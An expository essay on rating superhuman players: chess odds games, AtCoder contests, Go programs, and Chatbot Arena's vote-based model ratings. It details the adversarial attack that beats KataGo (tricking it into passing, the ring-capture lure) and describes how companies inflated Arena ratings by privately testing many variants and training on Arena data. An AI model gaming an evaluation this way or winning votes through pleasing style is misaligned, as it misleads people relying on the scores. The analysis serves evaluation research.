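In the nineteenth century, strong chess players often gave weaker ones odds by starting without a pawn, a knight or a rook. People graded amateurs by the handicap they needed, so someone might be known as a "rook player". Odds make games between unequal players more informative, because the information from each game is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the stronger side's expected score. At Stockfish's nominal lead of 846 points over Carlsen, p(1−p) is 0.0076. If odds bring the engine's expected score down to 71%, p(1−p) rises to 0.206, and each game provides about 27 times as much information.

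Engines were not always good at giving odds. In 2008 Rybka gave knight odds to John Meyer, a FIDE Master, and lost all four games. *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives Komodo Dragon's combined record in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters as 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

Volunteers then trained versions of Leela Chess Zero (listed as Lc0 on rating lists) to play with missing pieces. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura drew a bullet match in which the bot gave him queen odds. Nakamura lost blitz matches 14–2 at knight odds and 9½–4½ at rook odds.

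Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), written by Kaufman, describes an event with slow games and prize money. It also gives the rook-odds bot's blitz results against grandmasters in the world's top 50:

| | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each person | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move |
| Opponents' average rating | 2166 | 2714 |
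| Leela's wins, draws, losses | 18, 8, 5 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Leela's performance rating | 2321 | 2909 |

Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so most of the nearly 600-point difference comes from the extra time people had in the slow games. With only 31 games, the slow rating has a standard error of nearly 60 points. It also depended on the opponents, and against titled players Leela performed at 2417. Kaufman explains that the bot plays as if its opponent is strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

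In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a bot that gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with 3 minutes per player plus 1 second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The bot's performance rating was 2582 based on its opponents' FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 based on their Lichess blitz ratings and 3036 based on their Chess.com blitz ratings.

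### What a knight is worth

All these ratings describe Leela with pieces missing. To find its rating with a full set, we would have to add what the missing pieces are worth in rating points, and that varies with the players' strength. In 2008 Kaufman estimated which players could give each other a knight and still have an even game:

| Player giving the knight | Player receiving it | Worth of the knight |
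|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |

Weak players often lose a piece by accident, so starting a piece ahead decides fewer of their games. Kaufman estimated that a knight's head start is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is about international master strength. But no human is rated 1,000 points above an international master, so that figure must rest on engines, whose ratings on the human scale we were trying to find.

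The value of draw odds, in which a draw counts as a win for the weaker side, varies even more, as Kaufman pointed out when questioning CCRL's draw model. Between equal players, draw odds are worth exactly D rating points, where D is the setting in that model. Using the values of D worked out earlier from CCRL's blitz list, draw odds are worth 78 points for AnMon, rated 2505, and 460 for Viridithas, rated 3742.

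The value of a handicap also depends on whether the stronger player has practiced with it. An early version of Leela's knight-odds bot lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. That December, with a specialized network, the bot beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. Ordinary progress in chess engines could hardly explain that much improvement in nine months. In a lost position, it helps to set problems for a fallible opponent. A player could know chess perfectly and still lack that skill, because every move from a lost position loses against perfect play.

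Giving an engine less computing time weakens it without removing any pieces, but the size of this handicap also varies. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a 1% change in speed changes the engine's rating by 2.10 points in short games and 1.43 in longer ones.

### Models in programming contests

Programming contests let people and AI models attempt the same problems, and a computer scores the results. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 past "heuristic" contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. The problems, such as planning delivery routes, have no known best answer, and a better program earns a higher score. The researchers worked out where each model would have finished among the original contestants. An Elo-like method turns that rank into a number called a performance, and AtCoder combines a person's performances into a rating.

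OpenAI's model o4-mini-high earned an AtCoder rating of 2104, in the top 11.8% of people. Imajuku and colleagues think this overstates its skill, because the rating rewards high performances without penalizing low ones. AtCoder designed it that way to encourage people to take risks and to enter contests that might not suit them. The model's results were more uneven than those of people with similar ratings. It reached a performance of 1600 on 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for those people, but it reached 2400 slightly more often (5.0% against 4.0%). Its average performance was 1520, in the top 22.3%. The researchers recommend using this average for models, since a model attempts every problem anyway.

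Neither measure helps once a model beats everyone. In AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final, Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) scored about 9.5% more than OpenAI's model, by the figures in Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's system beat all the finalists in the heuristic division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It also solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

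The heuristic final did not produce a rating, because AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists no range of players for whom the contest was rated. A rating would have revealed little. Suppose the winner of a contest receives the rating at which, under Elo's formula, the expected number of people finishing ahead is 0.5. Against 12 people rated 3000, the winner would receive 3545, whether their score was 1% or 100% higher than the runner-up's. Against 24 such people, the same performance would earn 3669.

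The scores themselves do show a margin. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, where the best human scored 498.27. That scale stops at 600, but heuristic contests have no maximum score, and Imajuku and colleagues expect them to keep distinguishing between AI systems that have passed the best people. However, a 10% lead may take a minor adjustment on one problem and a new idea on another. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score in the 2026 final.

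### Odds for a general model

Testers could handicap a general AI model by giving it less computing or fewer tools, much as a chess engine gives up a rook in an odds game. *ALE-Bench* in effect measured such a handicap. Each model first gave a single answer, with retries only if its program failed to run. Then it spent four hours improving its program with feedback from test runs.

| Model | Average performance, one answer | After four hours | Gain |
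|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1217 | 448 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1352 | 520 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1520 | 679 |

Losing the four hours thus lowered one model's rating by 448 points and another's by 679. The effect also varied with the type of problem. For o4-mini-high, the four hours added 811 points on problems from short contests and 499 on those from contests lasting a week or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more on the problems from long contests (613 points) than on those from short ones (451). In Ginsburg's results, a method that generates, tests and revises many solutions raised one model's score on the 2025 olympiad from 291 to 468 contest points.

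Neither experiment used the handicap to arrange an even contest with people. A tester could cut a model's computing until experts scored 50% against it, then add back the strength the model lost. For models weaker than the experts, the tester can measure the gain from extra computing in contests with people, as in *ALE-Bench*. For a model that beats every expert, the last part of that gain is above the level of the best human, so the tester would have to measure it against other models.

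## Go: a rating far above human level and a weak opponent that wins

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Since about 2017, when the best human players stopped beating the top programs, developers have had to measure their programs against other programs. Draws are rare, so ratings can spread far above human level. In 2022, however, researchers trained a program that beats KataGo, the strongest public Go program, in 97% of games but loses to beginners.

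### Scales for Go programs

On the Computer Go Server, programs play one another automatically, and the old program GNU Go is fixed at 1800 as an anchor. A newcomer starts at the average rating of the active programs, so a strong one takes points from the others as it rises, much as underrated juniors do in human chess. In an example from the server's operator, if a program rated 3600 is alone at the top and a version of KataGo that should be rated 4000 arrives, the two settle at about 3550 and 3950. One program based on Leela Zero ended up at 3102 on the server's running list, while BayesElo, which fits all the games at once, put it at 3670. The operator then fixed it at 3670 to give the list an anchor near the top.

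DeepMind tied the rating scale for its AlphaGo programs to professional players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) rated the first version from games against other programs and anchored the scale by setting the rating of Fan Hui, the European champion, at 2908. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated it using a tournament between AlphaGo versions and the results of two matches against people. They explained that without those matches, self-play would have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high.

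| Program | Rating | Human games in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | none |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | none |

A 4–1 score corresponds to a lead of 241 points, with a standard error of about 195. The next 1,446 points, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero, were measured in games between programs. If self-play exaggerated the gaps lower on the scale, it probably exaggerated these too, and ten games against humans could not correct them. DeepMind (2017) reports that Master had also beaten the world's best players, including the top-ranked Ke Jie, but winning every game sets only a lower limit on a rating.

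Since 2020, KataGo's creator, David Wu, and many volunteers have trained 958 successive networks and rated them from about 2.1 million games. According to KataGo's training site, the ratings may be "mildly inflated" because the networks play only one another. Both sides get the same number of visits (positions examined before each move), which favors large, slow networks. Wu explains in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that the project chooses the strongest network by subtracting two standard errors from each rating and taking the highest result. A new network with a few lucky games is therefore unlikely to come first.

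One network in that discussion had a rating of about 13,227. The best human player in 2022 had a rating of 3845 on goratings.org, which lists professional players. The two scales have no common zero point, so these ratings can't be compared directly. If they could, the difference would mean odds of more than 10²³ to 1 in the network's favor.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) places KataGo on the same rating scale as professional players through a chain of comparisons. The chain starts with ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

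| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Best human in 2022 | 3845 |
| ELF OpenGo, assuming a lead of 400 points | 4245 |
| ELF OpenGo's final network | 4395 |
| An early KataGo network with the same amount of search | 4395 |
| KataGo's 2022 network without search | 2738 |
| The same network with 512 visits | 4500 |

The first step is partly a guess, because ELF OpenGo's twenty straight wins show with 95% confidence only that it would score at least 83%, a lead of 277 Elo points. Using that lead would lower every later estimate by about 120 points, but KataGo with 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above the best human.

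Other chains are much less stable. Wang and colleagues also estimated the rating of a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, that had never played a person. The estimate was 3174 when the chain started from GNU Go. When it started from the program Pachi, the estimate was 3813 at one search setting and 3419 when Pachi searched ten times as much. By these estimates, the same program could be around 300th in the world or almost level with the best human.

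### A weak program that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues developed an adversary, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent. KataGo learns by playing itself, but the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions, and later gave KataGo more search.

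A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on the official count. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

They repeated the training against this repaired version. The second adversary, which took 14% of KataGo's training compute, lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The trick also works against KataGo without the passing repair:

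| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits throughout. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Going from 4,096 visits to 10 million is about 11 doublings, and by the KataGo project's rule of thumb, doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 points against other KataGo networks. The extra search would therefore add 1,700 to 2,800 points, if the rule holds at that level. Against the adversary, it added about 460 points, reducing the adversary's lead from 623 to 164. In five positions where KataGo had made the losing move with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

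The adversary plays poorly against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On KGS, an online Go server, it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a beginner. It was at a disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped it much.

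People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat anyone. The same method beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each.

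The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but a beginner should not win any games against either program.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu set a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never beat the new network. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary had become more specialized, and its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

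In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other repairs. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the neighborhood-based design might cause the misjudgment. Each row of the table gives the result of a new ring attack on the repaired program.

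| Program attacked | Its visits | New attack's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. An adversary made it give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits, though this attack did much worse against deeper search.

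The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. One adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But each defense covered too few cases. Rings differ in size, position and the group inside them. A person who understands one ring can handle the rest, while KataGo seems to learn them piecemeal.

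KataGo switched its self-play to transformers in the late summer of 2026, for strength and efficiency. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect that this change alone will remove the weakness.

### An average without a floor

KataGo's rating would hardly change if the adversary joined its rating pool for a few games. Suppose KataGo scores 50% in 1,000 games against equals, then plays ten games against the adversary, whose rating is held at a beginner's level. Elo's formula predicts ten wins for KataGo, but it averages only 0.27 wins. Fitting all 1,010 games together lowers its rating by about 7 points. An opponent who always used the attack would still win nearly every game.

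A rating summarizes a player's average results against the opponents in a pool, weighted by the number of games against each. It doesn't guarantee any minimum score against an opponent outside the pool. A player's *exploitability* is the most that a specialized opponent could gain against it. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, so an adversary's success gives only a lower bound.

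Two players with equal ratings can differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), two programs for a card game were closely matched head to head but 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That comparison used only one training run per program.

The adversary's rating depends almost entirely on which opponents it plays. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it above 5100 on the professional scale, nearly 1,300 points ahead of the best human. On the KGS Go server, it ranked below GNU Go, a program that Wang and colleagues place about 2,070 points below Lee Sedol.

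Such a circle of results is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors. The table gives each row's score against each column, and its rating if every pair plays equally often.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Paper | 100% | – | 0% | 0 |
| Scissors | 0% | 100% | – | 0 |

The ratings are equal, as in the earlier cycle of A, B and C. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) states that Elo has no predictive power in games like this.

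If KataGo beats a professional 99% of the time, the professional beats the adversary 99% of the time, and the adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time, their Elo ratings are within 8 points of one another when each pair plays equally often. In a real pool the ratings would be far apart, because KataGo plays many games against professionals or other programs for every game against such an adversary.

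### More than one number

Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, extended Elo's formula to describe cycles. In the simplest version, each player has a rating r and two more numbers, a and b, which can be drawn as a point on a plane. The chance that player i beats player j is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = r_i − r_j + (a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j).

Here r is in natural-logarithm units, each worth 174 Elo points. If a and b are zero for everyone, this is the ordinary Elo formula. We can describe a cycle by giving three players equal ratings and spacing their (a, b) points evenly around a circle. With a radius of 2, each player beats the next about 97% of the time, close to the results in the Go example. A result of exactly 0% or 100% would need an infinite x. Bertrand and colleagues handle this case in a later version of the method.

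The formula's extra numbers have to be estimated from games that reveal the cycle. Before 2022, KataGo's results included no games against a ring specialist, so this formula would have predicted its loss no better than Elo's.

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed *Nash averaging*, which changes how much each opponent counts. It finds a weighted mix of players from the pool that no single player can beat on average, then scores every player against that mix. Adding a copy of an existing player doesn't change the scores, because the copy and the original share the original's weight. This is useful for a pool like KataGo's, which has hundreds of related networks.

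If the pool contains only KataGo and a professional, KataGo gets all the weight. Once the adversary joins, KataGo, the professional and the adversary each get about a third, and all three have the same score. The equal scores describe the three matchups fairly, but they are an odd way to describe the skill of a beginner-level program. The method is also so sensitive that one specialist can change the scores by playing only a few games.

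### Cycles near the top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offered a reason to expect fewer cycles among strong players. They pictured the ways of playing a game as a spinning top, where height represents the kind of strength that a rating can describe and width represents the number of cycles among players at that height. The top narrows towards its upper end because there are many mediocre ways to play, with different strengths and weaknesses, but few ways to play almost perfectly.

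They proved that a wide class of games has this shape and looked for it in nine real games. To find the layers, they computed the mix used in Nash averaging, took its members as the highest layer, removed them, and repeated the process with everyone left. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games people played on two chess websites, both by this method and by counting three-player cycles.

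Wang and colleagues contrast their result with this claim. KataGo is near the top of Go by any rating, yet it belongs to a cycle in which it beats professionals, professionals beat a program that amateurs can also beat, and that program beats KataGo. The theorem can still be true, because KataGo may be well below the narrow tip. A perfect player would not lose a ring of stones that a novice could save. A high rating therefore does not show that a player is near the tip.

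The evidence from real games also depends on which players are sampled. The highest layer would look narrow unless the pool included the adversary, a 17-kyu program that the layering method would put there beside KataGo. People on a chess website try to beat many opponents, and few would spend months learning to beat only one.

Czarnecki and colleagues' lesson about training fits KataGo's case better. A program that practices against a single opponent can cycle through strategies without improving, so it needs a varied population of opponents, large enough to cover the cycles at its level. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes KataGo's weakness, because an opponent with the same weakness rarely exploits it. They suggest training with populations as one possible remedy.

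### What the ratings still predict

Amateurs and professionals had played against KataGo and used it to analyze games for three years before 2022, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. Rings of this kind are very rare in normal play. They had appeared in much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games, according to a commenter's estimate in *Go has been un-solved*. A rating that ignores the attack is therefore almost exactly right for opponents who play ordinary Go.

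*Adversarial policies in Go* estimates the transformer program's rating from games against KataGo. At 32,768 visits, the estimate is 3877 on the professional scale, about the level of the best human. The program then played humans directly, on KGS and in three games against professionals, two of which it won. Three games can't confirm a rating, but the results were consistent with the estimate, which relied on a chain of comparisons mainly between programs. With twice as many visits, the same program lost 78% of its games to an adversary.

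Wang and colleagues had a similar check for KataGo without search. Their chain gave it a rating of 2738, the level of a weak professional, and its rank on the Go server KGS was close to those of Europe's top 100 players.

These predictions hold as long as opponents keep playing as they did when the ratings were made. A forum thread titled *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a 5-kyu amateur, far below professional level, who had already reported using the attack successfully. As more people learn the attack, an unchanged version of KataGo will score worse against them, just as SSDF believed its chess computers did once people had learned their weaknesses.

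## The chatbot arena: ratings that rest on human votes

In Go, the rules determine who won, even if nobody watching understands why. Chatbot Arena rates AI models as if they were players, but a person decides each game by voting for one of two answers.

### From votes to ratings

LMSYS, a research group that began at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in the spring of 2023. The project later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. A visitor types a question or request, called a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor then votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. In the first rating table, published in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the model Vicuna-13B led with a rating of 1169.

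At first, LMSYS updated the ratings vote by vote, much as a chess federation does. In December 2023 it switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, because a chatbot, unlike a human player, stays the same. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that running updates give recent votes more weight, while a plain Bradley-Terry fit ignores when people voted.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1527, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1512, and the tenth-ranked model had 1501. By Elo's formula, the leader should score only 54% against the tenth-ranked model.

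### The fixed reference

The votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the operators have to choose where the scale starts. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes multiplying the fitted numbers by 400 and adding 1000 as "purely cosmetic". A copy of the early rating code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, then shifts the whole list so that Meta's LLaMA-13B has a rating of 800.

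The reference now appears to be Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023. Its rating is 1114 on recent copies of the board, with a margin of error of zero, which only a player whose rating is fixed can have. The operators presumably chose 1114 to keep the new scale in line with the old one.

Mixtral was in 360th place in November 2026, and LLaMA-13B was second to last. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Mixtral by 413 points, so it should score about 92% against it. Few people would learn much from that comparison, and Arena retires old models from voting. Arena therefore links the reference to the leaders through a chain of models that different people judged in different years, much as SSDF links its old chess computers to its new ones.

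### An engine list with a human referee

Arena's method has a lot in common with CCRL's:

| | CCRL | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Fixed versions of programs | Mostly fixed versions of models |
| Starting point of a game | An opening of up to 12 moves a side | Whatever the visitor asks |
| Pairings | Testers choose, avoiding large gaps | The site chooses, usually at random |
| Referee | The rules of chess | The visitor |
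| No winner | A draw | A tie or "both are bad" |

Arena's prompts change with its visitors and its software, whereas CCRL can use the same openings for years. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. These conversations had longer and harder prompts and more programming. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

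A frozen model's rating can therefore move. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), an automated copy of the board from 11 February, rates Claude Opus 4.6 at 1503, with a margin of 9 points. In November its rating was 1496. Between an earlier snapshot from Arena and the November board, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from 1500 to 1493 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 1493 to 1498. A shift in the scale's origin can't explain movements in opposite directions, but chance could explain changes this small.

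### Length and formatting

Voters like long answers with headings, lists and bold type. A company can add these without making its model any more accurate. In August 2024 the operators introduced "style control", which Arena describes as giving length its own rating, as if it were another player. In its simplest form, the chance that A beats B becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = r_A − r_B + γ·(s_A − s_B).

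Here r is a model's rating in natural-logarithm units, s measures a feature of its answer, such as length, and γ is the value voters place on that feature. The fit estimates γ and the ratings together from the votes. The first version had four such terms, for length, headings, bold type and lists.

Suppose A wins 54% of its votes against B, a lead of 28 points, and A's longer answers add 30 points to its rating. Style control removes those 30 points, which puts A 2 points below B. LMSYS (2024) found that this correction changed the order of real models. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third.

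Style control has been the default on Arena's main board since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models in the same way. A 100-point lead now predicts that a model will win 64% of the votes when the two answers have the same style. A model whose answers are usually longer would win a different share.

The correction can also remove too much or too little. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and the fit will treat part of that advantage as style. It can't correct for features that nobody measures, such as flattery or a confident tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, adds a correction for how long an answer takes to load.

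### The Leaderboard Illusion

Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favored a few large companies. Some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and published only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

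Choosing the best of many results inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes for each model. By the error formula given earlier, a rating from 1,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest rating among 27 identical variants will on average be two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. That is nearly the gap between first and tenth place on the November board.

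Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed the large companies' models more often and retired fewer of them. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30%. More data helps a company train its models to please Arena's voters. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test that imitates the site. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes their conclusion that such practices lead to "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics rather than general model quality".

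Arena's operators defend private testing by arguing that companies try out many variants internally anyway, and that testing them under codenames gives the public a say in which one is released. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow a company to test several variants, but a privately tested model's public rating counts as preliminary until the model has enough new votes after its release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and says that it weights the votes when fitting the ratings so that uneven sampling doesn't bias them.

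New votes remove the 22 points that came from luck, because a variant's luck in the first votes won't carry over. The company still benefits from having tested 27 variants that really differ, since it will release the one that voters like best and new votes will confirm their preference. Even with weighted votes, a rating still depends on which other models are in the pool if one number per model can't describe all the matchups.

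Stricter rules would not solve everything. *Leaderboard Hacking* argues that a leaderboard that relies on the Bradley-Terry model can be manipulated even if its operators are impartial.

### Voters who become harder to please

Chess ratings can drift because the players change, but on Arena the voters can change while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1,260,967 votes between fixed versions of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

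Individual voters became harsher. Among voters tracked by internet address for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later also started out harsher. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because the share rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people raised their standards or looked more closely for flaws.

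Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share in August was within about 2 percentage points of its share in January. That share had fallen by up to 9 points in the months after May 2023, but few people were voting then.

This favors a rating system that uses comparisons, since a demanding voter is equally demanding of both models. But harsher voters can still change how many points separate two models. The early code counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Suppose 19% of votes are ties and the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that have a winner. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3%, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 77 points to 68, though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. If only votes with a winner counted, the lead would be 120 points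 in both cases. Draws have a similar effect on engine ratings.

For absolute judgments, Chen and colleagues propose using pairs of frozen models as an anchor. For each of 18 models, they measured the monthly change in "both are bad" votes using only pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting this change reduced the average rise for the 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

That method worked because voters had become harsher towards all models by about the same amount. It would not correct for a change in taste. If voters tired of bulleted lists, models that use many of them would lose votes to models that don't, and their ratings would fall even though no model had changed.

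### Where the scale fails

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether one rating per model predicts the votes. In 1.8 million votes, they found that comparisons between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry fit predicts, and comparisons between models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. They attribute this to voters judging two similar answers only on the few details that differ.

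Sonas and Tomic suspected a similar effect in chess, where the rating gaps between programs seemed too wide because the programs had so much in common. On Arena, the effect matters most to a company comparing its new version with the old one. A correction with four to six extra numbers removed about half of the error and barely changed the order of the models. The fit is therefore a fairly sound summary of how people vote, though it doesn't show whether their votes reward the better answer.

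### Which tasks reveal superhuman skill

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, takes "superhuman" to mean far better than the top humans, and argues that on many tasks we would not notice such capability. He imagines someone in 1970 who wants to measure the progress of Mac Hack VI, a chess program that won some tournaments but was no match for grandmasters. Grandmasters could have graded its moves, and this method would have worked for decades but failed by the late 1990s, because the moves they preferred were not always the ones that won. Chess avoided this problem because programs could play each other.

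Manheim's other examples differ in what could reveal such skill and what might hide it:

| Task | What could reveal superhuman skill | What might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof that people can check | Tests on which people and AI both get full marks |
| Driving | The number of accidents | Speed limits, which hide how fast a car could safely go |
| Diagnosis | Patients who later develop the disease | Nobody may go back and check |
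| Treatment | The health of patients who receive it | Doctors may reject advice that looks wrong |

In diagnosis, a better model might appear worse. If it finds a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, the test counts that as a false alarm, though the patient's later illness could show that the model was right. Manheim thinks treatment is harder still to judge, because if doctors never follow the model's advice, there is no outcome to look at. A randomized trial could provide outcomes by comparing the model's treatment with the usual one, but someone would first have to agree to try a treatment that doctors consider a mistake.

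An Arena vote is closer to a grandmaster grading a move than to the result of a chess game. Arena does resemble Manheim's chess example in that models compete and a standard formula rates them.

### When the voter cannot tell

The AI engineer Chip Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, is more hopeful about comparisons. It is easier to say which of two songs is better than to give either a score, and people may be able to compare two pieces of writing that they could not have written themselves. Huyen makes an exception for questions with a correct answer. Someone who asks a model for help with a math problem usually doesn't know the solution, so asking them to choose between two solutions doesn't help them.

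Suppose model A is right and B wrong on 30% of prompts, B is right and A wrong on 10%, and their answers are equally good on the rest. Voters who can recognize a correct answer give A 60% of their votes. Those who can't either choose at random or vote for B 55% of the time because its style is more pleasing.

| Voters who recognize the right answer | A's lead if the others guess | A's lead if the others prefer B's style |
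|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 35 | 17 |
| 33% | 23 | 0 |
| 10% | 7 | −24 |

When voters guess, the gap between the models shrinks but the better one stays ahead, whereas a shared preference for something other than correctness can reverse the order. In the bottom right cell, the fit correctly predicts that B will win more votes, and a million more votes would only reduce the margin of error. Style control would help if voters preferred B for its length or formatting, but not if they were persuaded by a mistake.

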